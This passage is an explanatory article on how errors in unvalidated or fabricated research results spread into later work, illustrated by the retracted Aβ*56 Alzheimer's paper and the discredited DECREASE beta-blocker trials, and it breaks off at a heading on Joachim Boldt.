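# Propagation of errors from unvalidated results into later research

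## How one research result comes to rest on another

The propagation of errors in research is the process by which a mistaken or fabricated finding enters later work that relies on it. Scientists seldom start from nothing. A chemist trusts a published reaction, a doctor trusts a published trial, and a mathematician cites a theorem without proving it again. When the earlier finding is wrong, the later work can go wrong with it, however careful the people who did it. (Physicists use the same phrase for the way measurement uncertainty carries through a calculation, which is a separate subject.)

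The risk is greatest with unvalidated results, meaning published or circulated findings that no independent replication, proof check or successful use has yet confirmed. Almost every finding starts out unvalidated, and publication does not change that, because peer reviewers judge the manuscript and rarely repeat the work behind it.

### What later researchers take from an earlier result

The most obvious way to reuse a result is as a premise, when a researcher argues that something is true because an earlier finding is true. Reliance on a method is less obvious, as when a laboratory adopts a published blood test or piece of software and makes hundreds of measurements with it. If the tool is faulty, every one of those measurements is suspect, even though nobody in the laboratory made a claim about the tool. Shared datasets cause a similar problem, and several teams that analyse the same flawed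 data will also tend to agree, which looks like confirmation.

Medicine relies heavily on meta-analysis, which statistically combines several studies' estimates into one. Large studies usually count for more, so a bad trial can shift the result a lot if it is big but hardly at all if it is small. A funder or company may also pay for a line of work because an early finding looked promising. If that finding is false, money and years are lost, but the later experiments need not be wrong. A well-run drug trial produces a sound result even if the reason for running it was mistaken.

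These differences matter when counting citations. Removing a dependent citation would undercut the citing paper's conclusion, whereas a background citation only supplies context. Reference lists do not mark which is which, so a reader has to work it out from the argument.

### An invented example

Six imaginary results about an imaginary hormone show how this plays out.

| Result | What the researchers conclude | What they cite | What the conclusion needs |
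| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood test | A new test measures the hormone accurately | Nothing in this table | Nothing in this table |
| Sleep survey | People low in the hormone sleep badly | Blood test | Blood test |
| Cross-check | The same, in other volunteers, with a different measuring technique | Sleep survey | Nothing in this table |
| Supplement trial | A supplement helps people low in the hormone to sleep | Blood test, sleep survey | Blood test |
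| Pooled estimate | Across this trial and two older ones, the average benefit is large | Supplement trial | Supplement trial |
| Shift-work study | Night shifts shorten sleep | Sleep survey | Nothing in this table |

A dependency graph has an arrow from each result to every result that depends on its being true. The graph here has three arrows: from the blood test to the sleep survey, from the blood test to the supplement trial, and from the supplement trial to the pooled estimate. The other three of the six citations are background.

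Suppose the blood test also reacts to a common painkiller. The blood test then contains a primary error, which is a mistake or fabrication introduced in the result itself. The sleep survey, the supplement trial and the pooled estimate contain inherited errors, meaning that they are wrong or unsupported only because something they depend on is wrong. The definition includes unsupported results because the survey's conclusion may well be true, and the cross-check reached it without the faulty test. The shift-work study is unaffected. The pooled estimate's reference list does not include the blood test, so a reader who checked every work on that list but went no further back could miss the problem.

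Suppose the blood test was published in 2010 and a chemist exposed the painkiller problem in 2018. The detection lag, the time between a flawed result's publication and its public exposure, is then eight years, and all the dependent work in this example was published during that time. The journal may then retract, or formally withdraw, the blood test paper. Retraction does not change the papers that cite it, so the survey, the trial and the pooled estimate stay in print as they were until somebody traces the citations that connect them to the blood test.

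In *Is This Correct?*, the computer scientists Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) model knowledge as a graph in which each new unit builds on older ones. They distinguish primary errors from "secondary" errors, which are inherited from older units. They also say that studies of error in science mostly ignore research that is wrong because its foundations are wrong, since the dependencies are hard to understand and control.

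### The arithmetic of chained premises

Suppose a conclusion needs ten premises, each 95% likely to be true, and suppose that the truth of one tells us nothing about the truth of the others. The chance that all ten hold is the product:

0.95 × 0.95 × … (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a result rests on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. The chance that all the premises are true is just under half with fourteen premises and 36% with twenty. A conclusion that rests on a false premise could still be true, but the argument for it has failed.

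A second, independent line of support for each premise improves the odds considerably. Suppose another team confirms each premise by a different route that also goes wrong 5% of the time. A premise loses its support only if both routes go wrong, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The probability that all ten premises keep at least one sound line of support is 0.9975¹⁰, or about 97.5%.

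Extra support helps more when it confirms each premise than when it supplies a separate argument for the conclusion. If the second team builds its own ten-premise argument instead of checking the original premises, each argument fails 40% of the time and both fail about 16% of the time, so the conclusion has a sound argument behind it with probability 84%. The same amount of work spent confirming the original premises one by one gave 97.5%. Confirming just one of them raises the probability only from 60% to 63%, unless that premise was much less certain than the rest.

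This calculation assumes that the two routes are independent. If both use the same cell culture or the same software, they can fail together. If 2 of the 5 percentage points of failure come from such a shared source, the chance that all ten premises keep their support falls from 97.5% to about 81%. Correlated errors are errors that several researchers, models or checkers tend to make together because they share a source, and they can make a large group of checkers worth only a few independent ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite an experiment in which nine AI models acting as judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

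Correlation among the premises themselves, by contrast, raises the chance that all of them hold. If ten premises, each 95% likely to be true, all rest on one blood test, the chance that all ten hold may be close to 95%, compared with about 60% if they were independent. But if the test fails, all ten fail.

### What peer reviewers catch

Journals try to make published results reliable through peer review, in which a few specialists read a manuscript and advise the editor whether to print it. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial that tested reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British general medical journal. Of 1,256 reviewers assessed, 609 agreed to take part. The researchers assigned reviewers at random to a day-long workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. To test them, the researchers took three published reports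 of randomised trials, disguised their origin, and wrote nine major and five minor errors into each.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. On the second paper, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors against 2.13 for the untrained group, but about six months later the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients that favours one treatment, but fewer than 40% of those who did not reject a paper noticed it.

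Early stopping may explain part of these counts, but not all of them. A reviewer who finds three fatal flaws has no need to look for a fourth. One reviewer from an earlier *BMJ* exercise with eight planted errors wrote to Times Higher Education that he had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to supply more if the editors wanted them. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped early too. However, all three of their test papers should have been rejected, and about a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second. The reviewers who let papers through also found fewer errors than those who rejected them, and early stopping would produce the opposite pattern.

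Reviewers seem to do no better with real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The *BMJ* tests were also easy in one respect, because the researchers had planted the errors in the manuscripts under review. To catch an inherited error, a reviewer would have to doubt a paper that the manuscript cites.

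### How often published results replicate

Replicating a finding means testing the same claim again with new evidence. In the best-known large-scale attempt, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies from three journals for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Of the original results, 97% were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. In the replications, 36% of the results were significant, and the effects were on average half as large.

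Economics experiments replicated more often, though in a much smaller sample. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), by Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at the California Institute of Technology, and his co-authors, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals. Eleven of them, or 61%, gave a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was 66% of the original size. In Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016), Camerer described four of the other seven as clear failures and three as near misses. Counting the near misses as successes would raise the rate to 78%. With only 18 experiments, the 61% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

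The newest and broadest replication project is SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA paid for. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They found a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of papers and 55.1% of claims. In nearly 10% of papers the new result was significant in the opposite direction. The median effect size, measured as a correlation from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

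A finding that did not replicate is not necessarily false. Tyner and colleagues note that a replication can also fail by chance, because it was badly designed, or because it differed from the original study in ways that seemed unimportant at the time. Their replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm conclusion. Combining each pair, with corrections for bias in the original, still gave evidence of some effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, but the combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect size than to the original's. Many of these effects are probably real but considerably smaller than first reported.

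An overestimated effect can lead later researchers to plan studies that are too small. Suppose a researcher expects a correlation of 0.25 but the true correlation is 0.10, matching the two SCORE medians. For an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect, the researcher will recruit about 123 people. That sample will detect the true effect only about one time in five, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 800 people. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, can then hide the failures. If four out of five such follow-ups go unpublished and the fifth appears in a journal, the published record shows an original finding and a successful confirmation. Tyner and colleagues found that the record was heavily weighted towards positive results when they examined every outcome in 200 of the papers, with 89.6% of 3,066 claims significant.

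Reproduction is a weaker test than replication because it only checks whether the same data and analysis give the same answer. Results often fail this test too. The Center for Open Science, which took part in SCORE, says that about half of the claims it evaluated reproduced precisely and about three quarters at least approximately. For *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from one leading journal. They could fully reproduce 58.2% when they started from the original researchers' cleaned dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Anyone who reuses a cleaned dataset therefore relies on cleaning steps that often cannot be reconstructed.

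These projects' replication rates come almost entirely from the social and behavioural fields, but they suggest that 95% is a generous figure for a new finding in those fields. If a conclusion needed three independent claims that each had a 49.3% chance of replicating, all three would replicate about 12% of the time. Retraction removes very few of the claims that fail to replicate, since journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand, by Gusev and Bernal Neira's count.

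### Compounding or dying out

One might expect errors to compound. Each researcher who builds on a false result adds a conclusion with the same fault, others build on that conclusion, and the longer the error goes undetected, the more work comes to depend on it. A longer chain of uncertain premises is also less likely to be entirely true, and publication bias hides the failures that should warn researchers off. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues warn that without some checks errors can overwhelm a cumulative process, although in their model errors die out if checks are frequent and deep enough.

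The opposing view is that researchers drop results that do not work. A chemist who builds on a reaction that never happened gets no product and tries something else, and eventually nobody in the field uses the reaction, whether or not a journal has withdrawn the paper. Brian Nosek, who presented the 2015 psychology results, was hopeful about science's ability to police itself, and The Psychologist quotes him calling the project an example of "self-correction". The project only partly supports this view, since testing those 100 studies took a large group of volunteers working for little individual credit. Researchers can abandon a result without such an effort, but if they leave no record, the next laboratory may waste time on it too.

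If errors compound, then when a famous result is found to be false, many of the papers citing it should depend on it, and treatments, theories or theorems should fail with it. If researchers instead drop what does not work, the result may have thousands of citations, but nearly all of them will be background, and the few groups that needed the result will have given up on it years before anyone announced that it was wrong.

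## The amyloid-beta star 56 paper in Alzheimer's research

In March 2006 *Nature* published a paper that blamed memory loss in mice on a protein cluster called amyloid-beta star 56. It was cited about 2,500 times before *Nature* retracted it in 2024. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Detours in the labyrinth of Alzheimer's disease*, Retraction Watch knew of no other retracted paper with so many citations. Some critics say the paper did a great deal of damage to later research, but most Alzheimer's researchers who have commented publicly say it changed very little.

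### The amyloid hypothesis and the search for a culprit

Alzheimer's disease usually begins with failing short-term memory. Patients' brains contain plaques, clumps of protein between the nerve cells. In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong identified the main component as amyloid-beta, a short fragment that cells cut from a longer protein. In 1991 Alison Goate and her colleagues found a mutation in the gene for that longer protein in a family with inherited Alzheimer's. Findings like these led to the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that a build-up of amyloid-beta starts the disease and leads to the other damage, including the death of nerve cells.

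The hypothesis does not explain why the amount of plaque in a brain is a poor guide to how impaired the person was. Charles Glabe, a biochemist at the University of California, Irvine, discussed this problem in a comment under *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation* (2022), a report on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers. He described how genetic evidence implicated amyloid-beta but the plaques did not match the impairment, so researchers reasoned that some unseen form of amyloid-beta had to be doing the harm. The obvious candidates were oligomers, small clusters of amyloid-beta molecules that stay dissolved instead of settling into plaques. Glabe wrote that "oligomers won by default" and that explanations born of necessity are always suspicious.

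Researchers had proposed in 1998 that oligomers cause the damage in Alzheimer's. Several laboratories then described oligomers of different sizes and shapes, each with its own name. Researchers still wanted a specific oligomer with a clear link to memory loss, which a drug company could have used as a target.

### What the 2006 paper claimed

*A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* (2006) appeared to identify a form of amyloid-beta that causes memory loss. Sylvain Lesné, a junior researcher in Karen Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota, wrote it with Ashe and six others. They studied Tg2576 mice, which carry a mutated human gene for the protein that amyloid-beta comes from. These mice have normal memory until they are about six months old. Their memory gets worse between six and fourteen months, although they have lost no nerve cells and form abundant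 plaques only later, so something other than plaques must cause the decline.

The team looked for a form of amyloid-beta that appeared when memory began to fail. A 2009 review, *Alzheimer's disease*, explains that single molecules and clusters of three and six were already present in younger mice with good memories, which seemed to rule them out as the cause. Clusters of nine and twelve appeared at the age when memory began to fail, and mice with higher levels of them had worse memories. The cluster of twelve weighed about 56 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular mass; one amyloid-beta molecule weighs about 4.5), so the team named it Aβ∗56, pronounced "A-beta star 56".

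The second experiment mattered more because a correlation in mice could have had many causes. Lesné purified Aβ∗56 from the brains of impaired mice, and colleagues injected it into the brains of young, healthy rats that had already learned a task. The rats' memory got worse, which looked like direct evidence that Aβ∗56 was enough to impair memory.

Lesné planned and carried out the biochemistry for that experiment, including the purification, while Ming Teng Koh and Michela Gallagher tested the rats' memory. However careful Koh and Gallagher were, their tests could show only that the injected liquid did harm. The claim that Aβ∗56 did the harm depended on Lesné's work, so an error in the purification could carry over into the paper's interpretation of the rat tests.

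### The altered images

Lesné's evidence consisted largely of Western blots, which sort the proteins in a sample by size and then make one of them visible. The researcher mixes the sample with a detergent that gives all the proteins a negative charge, puts it at one end of a slab of gel and applies a voltage. Small proteins move through the gel faster than large ones. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a thin membrane and adds a labeled antibody that sticks to the protein of interest, which appears as dark bands. A band's position shows the protein's approximate size, and its darkness gives a rough measure of the amount. Researchers usually also include a control, a protein that every sample should contain in equal amounts, to show that they loaded the samples equally.

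Even in an honest image, a band at 56 kilodaltons shows only that the antibody bound something of about that size. Alzforum's *Aβ Star is Born?* (2006) reported that Lesné's team also analysed the purified material by mass spectrometry and found amyloid-beta as a major component. But preparing the sample might create or break up clusters, and several researchers suspected that Aβ∗56 formed in the test tube.

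*Nature*'s *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) says that figures in the paper show splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Splicing can put bands from different gels side by side. Duplication presents one measurement as two, and in one figure that Alzforum reproduced, the bands for two supposedly different control proteins were exact copies. An eraser can remove a band that contradicts the claimed result. The images therefore cannot count as evidence that Aβ∗56 exists, although the alterations do not prove that it doesn't. The notice adds that the surviving records are not good enough to verify the data.

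### From failed replications to retraction

Other laboratories began looking for Aβ∗56 soon after the paper appeared. In 2008 Dennis Selkoe, a prominent amyloid researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and his colleagues reported that they could not find it in human brain tissue or spinal fluid. This was not a direct replication, because the original claim was about mice. Dominic Walsh, who worked with Selkoe, wrote in a comment on Alzforum that their group had also failed to find it in mouse brains, a result they reported in a 2009 paper. Ashe had sent them detailed protocols and joined conference calls to work out what was going wrong, but they eventually gave up.

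Most of the other failed attempts to reproduce the result went unpublished. A group at the Uniformed Services University in Maryland tried for about a year and moved on. Cure Alzheimer's Fund (2022), a charity that pays for research, says it funded one project to reproduce the result, and when that failed it decided to fund nothing else that relied on Aβ∗56. Many researchers told Alzforum that they had tried and failed, and most had not published the attempt.

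Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, came across the images while examining research behind simufilam, an Alzheimer's drug from the company Cassava Sciences. A lawyer had hired him for that work in late 2021 on behalf of two neuroscientists who stood to profit if Cassava's shares fell. Schrag searched PubPeer, a website where scientists post concerns about published papers, and found complaints about Lesné's figures. He later flagged figures in 20 of Lesné's papers, 10 of which involved Aβ∗56. He found nothing suspicious in papers from Ashe's laboratory that Lesné had not co-authored.

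Schrag reported his concerns in January 2022 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, and to the journals. *Nature* added a warning to the paper on 14 July. A week later *Science* published "Blots on a field?", a six-month investigation by the journalist Charles Piller. Two independent image analysts, Elisabeth Bik and Jana Christopher, and several Alzheimer's researchers, including Selkoe, had examined Schrag's evidence for *Science*, and all agreed that the figures had real problems. The detection lag was sixteen years and four months. For most of that time specialists already doubted the result, but they attributed the trouble to a difficult protein or a laboratory artefact. Walsh had long since dismissed Aβ∗56 as an artefact but says he did not doubt Lesné's or Ashe's integrity until 2022.

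Ashe at first declined to discuss the allegations against Lesné, though she wrote that it was devastating to learn that a co-worker might have misled her. She later acknowledged on PubPeer that the paper contained manipulated images but maintained that they did not affect its conclusions. She asked *Nature* for a correction, but the editors thought this insufficient, so she asked for a retraction as the only option left. *Nature* published the retraction in July 2024. Six of the eight authors agreed to it, Lesné disagreed, and Austin Yang did not reply to the editors.

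News From The States reports that the University of Minnesota said in 2023 that it had cleared Lesné of misconduct over the *Nature* paper while inquiries into his other papers continued. The university later alerted journals to "data integrity concerns" in four of his papers, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025). Lesné's resignation took effect on 1 March 2025. The university gave no specific reason for his departure, and he did not respond to requests for comment.

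In 2026, the journal Neurobiology of Aging withdrew a paper because one of its figures appeared to duplicate a figure from the 2006 paper (*Retraction notice*, 2026). The withdrawn paper dated from 2011, according to Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026). The withdrawal came almost four years after Schrag's findings became public.

### The dispute over the damage

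Arguments that the paper did serious damage mainly concern money and time. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, treated the paper's 2,300 citations and the $1.6 billion that NIH was spending on amyloid projects in the 2022 fiscal year as signs of its influence. Fronteras Desk's *Key Alzheimer's disease research may stem from faked data* reported that the work may have misdirected research and funding for 16 years. Bik said that the findings led many other studies in the wrong direction and gave patients false hope. Beth Stutzmann, a neuroscientist at Rosalind Franklin University, said on Alzforum that false data supporting a dominant theory makes it harder for researchers with other theories to get funded.

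Selkoe and Jeffrey Cummings, who directs a neuroscience centre at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, replied in *Science* with *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers* (2022), arguing that the paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the amyloid hypothesis. They say researchers had established by 2008 that they could not replicate the finding, so the field "policed itself" without knowing about any misconduct. They add that about 16% of Alzheimer's drugs in development are based on the amyloid hypothesis, and that only a few of these directly target oligomers and none targets Aβ∗56.

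Both men have reasons to defend amyloid research. Selkoe is a director of the biotechnology company Prothena, and Cummings has consulted for about thirty companies, several of which have amyloid drugs. These ties are a good reason to check their claims against other evidence, and the claim about drugs is the easiest to check.

Almost none of the amyloid drugs could have depended on the 2006 paper, because they act on other forms of the protein. Acumen Pharmaceuticals, which is developing an oligomer drug, reviewed the drugs' targets on Alzforum. One group of pills aimed to reduce single amyloid-beta molecules, and the antibody solanezumab bound to them. Aducanumab and donanemab mainly target plaques, and lecanemab targets protofibrils, which are larger soluble clusters. Acumen's own antibody binds oligomers of many sizes, and its developers made it with a preparation that dates from 1998.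 Lecanemab came out of Uppsala University, where researchers had been studying a mutation that produces large soluble clusters since at least 2001. Its inventor wrote that he had found the Aβ∗56 claim highly unlikely when he read it in 2006.

Acumen competes with some of these companies and has a stake in the oligomer debate, but BioCentury's *Suspect papers on β-amyloid have little bearing on Alzheimer's therapies* (2022) gives a matching account. Ashe agrees, for a different reason. She distinguishes "type 1" oligomers, which include Aβ∗56, from the "type 2" form found in plaques, and says that drug developers have repeatedly targeted type 2 and never type 1. On her view, the failure of the amyloid drugs is not evidence for or against Aβ∗56. These accounts imply that the billions spent on those trials were not a result of this paper.

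GEN's $1.6 billion grant figure covers all amyloid research, so we can't tell from it how much went to Aβ∗56 or would have gone elsewhere without it. Mathias Jucker, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Tübingen, thinks the field would have developed the same way without the paper. This is a guess, but the dates support it. Oligomer research began eight years before the paper appeared, and Acumen's founders count more than 5,000 articles on the subject since 1998.

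Alzforum found few if any papers from outside Ashe's and Lesné's laboratories that depended on Aβ∗56 being real. The two laboratories' own papers extended the claim to new areas. In a 2017 study, Lesné and his co-authors reported that Aβ∗56 leads to changes in tau, the other protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's. *Science Signaling*, which published the study, has since attached a warning to it. Other laboratories mostly cited the original paper as background. Cure Alzheimer's Fund says that researchers widely cited it as general support for the idea that oligomers matter. Articles that cite it for that purpose have other evidence for the idea.

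The defenders are right up to this point, but "policed itself" is too generous. The laboratories that failed to find Aβ∗56 mostly told their friends, so researchers without those connections had only the published record. In 2020, twelve years after Selkoe's first negative results, the review article *The Toxicity and Polymorphism of β-Amyloid Oligomers* still described Aβ∗56 as generally considered toxic to nerve cells. A group at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf complained on Alzforum that peer reviewers had repeatedly asked it to demonstrate Aβ∗56 in its samples, which it never managed to do, and asked who those reviewers were if everybody had doubted the finding all along.

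The loss supported by the evidence is many months of work in laboratories that repeated one another's failures, plus whatever the two Minnesota laboratories spent on a doubtful protein. Schrag also says that money and people were wasted on trying to replicate fraudulent research, but he attributes the lack of a cure to the complexity of the disease, not to misconduct.

### Whether amyloid stands without the paper

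The amyloid hypothesis has support that does not depend on Aβ∗56. The strongest evidence is that people with certain inherited mutations in the gene for the amyloid precursor protein develop Alzheimer's early. Goate's team reported the first such family fifteen years before Lesné's paper.

Drug trials are a more direct test, and their results are mixed. An early vaccine called AN1792 cleared much of the plaque from some patients' brains, yet they declined as fast as untreated patients. Many later trials also failed. Lecanemab did better in a trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's, whose results came out in late 2022, a few months after the exposure. Over 18 months, patients on the drug declined about 27% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Doctors disagree about whether a patient would notice it. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that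 amyloid is a minor cause, or that the drugs come too late. Neither conclusion depends on whether Aβ∗56 exists, because the evidence from mutations and drug trials does not rely on the 2006 paper.

### Ashe's later evidence for the protein

Ashe still says the protein is real. In 2022 she wrote that staff in her laboratories "regularly and reproducibly" detect it in some mice of two strains. She thinks Aβ∗56 is unstable, which would make it hard to detect, and that other groups need to follow careful procedures to see it.

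Ashe's laboratory has since tried to redo the central experiments. *Aβ∗56 is a stable oligomer that impairs memory function in mice* (Liu, Lapcinski and colleagues, 2024) reported the protein in three strains of Alzheimer's mice. It also reported that injecting the purified protein into young, healthy mice made their memory worse. The study appeared a few months before the retraction, and Ashe presented it as confirmation of the 2006 results. A conference abstract, *Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß∗56 is associated with Alzheimer's dementia independently of amyloid pathology* (Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe, 2025), extended the claim to brain tissue from people who had died with Alzheimer's.

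These studies deserve some weight because Ashe is a respected scientist, Schrag found no problems in the work she did without Lesné, and the new experiments do not reuse the old images. But they come from the laboratory that made the original claim, and they use some of the same tools, including A11, an antibody that recognises oligomers in general. If the method produces a misleading band, the same people will probably get that band again when they repeat the experiment.

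In 2013 Ashe's laboratory reported finding Aβ∗56 in human spinal fluid. In Landhuis's *Aβ∗56 Found in Human CSF, Correlates With Tau?*, Ashe said she was "very convinced" that it was amyloid-beta, and her team had run checks to rule out a related protein. In 2019 her group published evidence that fragments of that related protein could have confused the result. A second paper that year described how common laboratory reagents can create false bands in Western blots of brain tissue. To her credit, Ashe published both papers, which show how easily a careful team can mistake something else for Aβ∗56.

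Ashe attributes the failures elsewhere to differences in how other groups prepare their samples. Lesné's preparation could instead be creating the cluster, which would equally explain why laboratories using other methods do not see it. Walsh's attempt counts against Ashe's explanation, since he had her protocols and advice, but he made it more than a decade before her laboratory described its current methods. A fair test would need a laboratory with no connection to Minnesota to purify the protein by the 2024 procedure, confirm its size with a technique that avoids detergent, and inject it into animals without the experimenters knowing which ones had received it. Both of the newer studies come from Ashe's own group, so Aβ∗56 remains unvalidated twenty years after she and Lesné announced it.

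## Falsified clinical trials that shaped treatment guidelines

Few laboratories outside Minnesota relied on Aβ∗56, so most Alzheimer's research was unaffected when it was exposed. Doctors rely on other people's findings much more directly, because they cannot read every trial of every drug they prescribe. Reviewers pool the trials of a treatment in a meta-analysis, a committee of specialists uses the pooled result to write a guideline, and doctors follow it. A meta-analysis reduces each trial to an effect size and a weight, and a guideline may reduce the whole meta-analysis to one graded recommendation. A faked trial can therefore affect patients whose doctors have never heard of it.

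### How one trial can flip a pooled estimate

Researchers usually compare death rates with a risk ratio, the rate among treated patients divided by the rate among those who did not get the treatment. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.2 means a 20% higher death rate with the treatment. They also give a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the difference is not statistically significant.

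In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each trial's weight is 1 divided by its variance, which measures how much the result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. The variance depends mostly on the number of deaths, so trials with many deaths get large weights. The calculation uses the logarithms of the risk ratios, because on that scale halving and doubling the risk are equally far from no effect.

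Suppose two honest trials find a drug harmful and a third, which is invented, makes it look excellent.

| Trial | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Risk ratio | Logarithm | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest trial A | 60 of 1,000 | 45 of 1,000 | 1.33 | 0.288 | 27.1 |
| Honest trial B | 60 of 1,000 | 45 of 1,000 | 1.33 | 0.288 | 27.1 |
| Faked trial | 45 of 2,000 | 90 of 2,000 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 30.9 |

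The variance of each honest trial is 1/60 − 1/1,000 + 1/45 − 1/1,000 = 0.0369, and 1/0.0369 gives the weight of 27.1. The two honest trials together give a risk ratio of 1.33 with an interval from 1.02 to 1.74, so the drug appears to kill people. Adding the faked trial changes the weighted average to

(27.1 × 0.288 + 27.1 × 0.288 − 30.9 × 0.693) / 85.1 ≈ −0.07

which converts back to a risk ratio of 0.93. The drug now looks slightly protective, though the interval (roughly 0.75 to 1.15) is too wide to be sure. The faked trial has only 36% of the weight. It can still flip the result because someone who invents data can make the effect as large as they like.

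Many meta-analyses use a random-effects method, which allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial. When trials disagree, this method gives them more equal weight, so a small faked trial can affect the combined result more than its size would suggest.

### The DECREASE trials of beta-blockers

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery strains the heart, and cardiologists hoped that starting the drugs beforehand would prevent heart attacks and deaths. Don Poldermans, a researcher at the Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, led a series of trials called DECREASE that seemed to show that it worked. His team stopped the first trial early, reporting an overwhelming survival benefit, and published it in 1999. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, an article critical of medical quality targets, a US government agency then called the practice one of the "clear opportunities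 for safety improvement". The National Quality Forum put it on a list of 30 safe practices, and two other US groups made it a measure of care quality. Poldermans later reported a further benefit in intermediate-risk patients in DECREASE IV.

The Brazilian Society of Cardiology notes that three randomised trials by other researchers in 2005 and 2006 did not confirm the protective effect of beta-blockers in patients at low or intermediate risk. In the 2008 POISE trial, 8,351 patients received either the beta-blocker metoprolol or a placebo. Patients on metoprolol had fewer heart attacks but were more likely to die.

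In 2009, the European Society of Cardiology still recommended starting beta-blockers before high-risk surgery and in patients with known coronary disease, with a weaker recommendation for other groups. With DECREASE included in the evidence, the combined effect on deaths was neutral, which allowed the society's experts to focus on the reduction in heart attacks. *Meta analysis of secure randomised controlled trials*, an NHS summary for health professionals, attributes the claimed survival benefit to the DECREASE data.

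Two investigations by Erasmus, the first in 2011, discredited the later trials. Raw data survived only for DECREASE VI, and the investigators concluded that those data were fictitious. They found about half of the patient record forms for DECREASE II and none for DECREASE V. No source documents remained for DECREASE III. For DECREASE IV, Poldermans's team had described a committee that judged patients' outcomes, but no such committee existed, and hospital records did not confirm many of the heart attacks. The investigation went back only ten years, so it did not cover the 1999 trial, which has not been proven unsound.

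British researchers then pooled the nine trials they still considered secure, with 10,529 patients in total, in a meta-analysis published in 2014. Of the 5,264 patients on beta-blockers, 162 died, compared with 129 of the 5,265 on placebo, a risk ratio of 1.27 (interval 1.01 to 1.60). The two DECREASE trials that met the same criteria, the first and the fourth, gave a risk ratio of 0.42 (0.15 to 1.23). Combining the two results by the method in the worked example gives about 1.21 (0.96 to 1.51). The DECREASE trials get less than 5% of the weight, yet including them makes the rise in deaths no longer statistically significant.

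In the secure trials, patients on beta-blockers had 27% fewer non-fatal heart attacks, but 73% more strokes and 51% more episodes of low blood pressure, which may explain the extra deaths. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), an evidence review for the American guideline, also reports that the DECREASE results differed from those of the other trials. The risk ratio for cardiovascular death was 0.17 in the DECREASE trials and 1.25 in the others, and excluding POISE did not change the pattern. The confidence interval for the other trials was 0.92 to 1.71, so the increase could be due to chance.

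### Why the estimates of excess deaths are disputed

The British researchers estimated that dropping the recommendation could prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in the UK. About 47,000 people there die each year within 30 days of a high- or intermediate-risk operation, and the researchers expected 21% fewer deaths if patients did not start a beta-blocker. This assumes that all of these patients would otherwise have started the drug because of the guideline. If only one in ten did, the same risk ratio implies about 1,200 preventable deaths. Even if all of them did, the confidence interval runs from about 500 to about 17,500.

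Cardiologists also disagree about whether POISE, which supplied most of the data, represents normal practice. Its patients first received metoprolol only two to four hours before surgery, at a dose some doctors consider high. Defenders of beta-blockers say starting earlier and raising the dose gradually might bring the benefits without the harm. The British researchers answered that the dose was equivalent to a conventional one and that the main evidence for a gradual start came from DECREASE. The American review found too little evidence outside DECREASE to judge the effects of starting two or more days before surgery.

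The largest retrospective study, of more than 780,000 patients, linked beta-blockers to lower mortality in high-risk patients and possible harm in low-risk ones. Its patients were not randomised, so differences between those who got the drugs and those who did not could explain part of that result. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, which drew on several meta-analyses, estimated one extra death for every 214 patients treated and one heart attack prevented for every 72. The recommendation probably caused some deaths, but the total cannot be estimated reliably without knowing how many patients started the drugs because of it.

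### Joachim Boldt and hydroxyethyl starch

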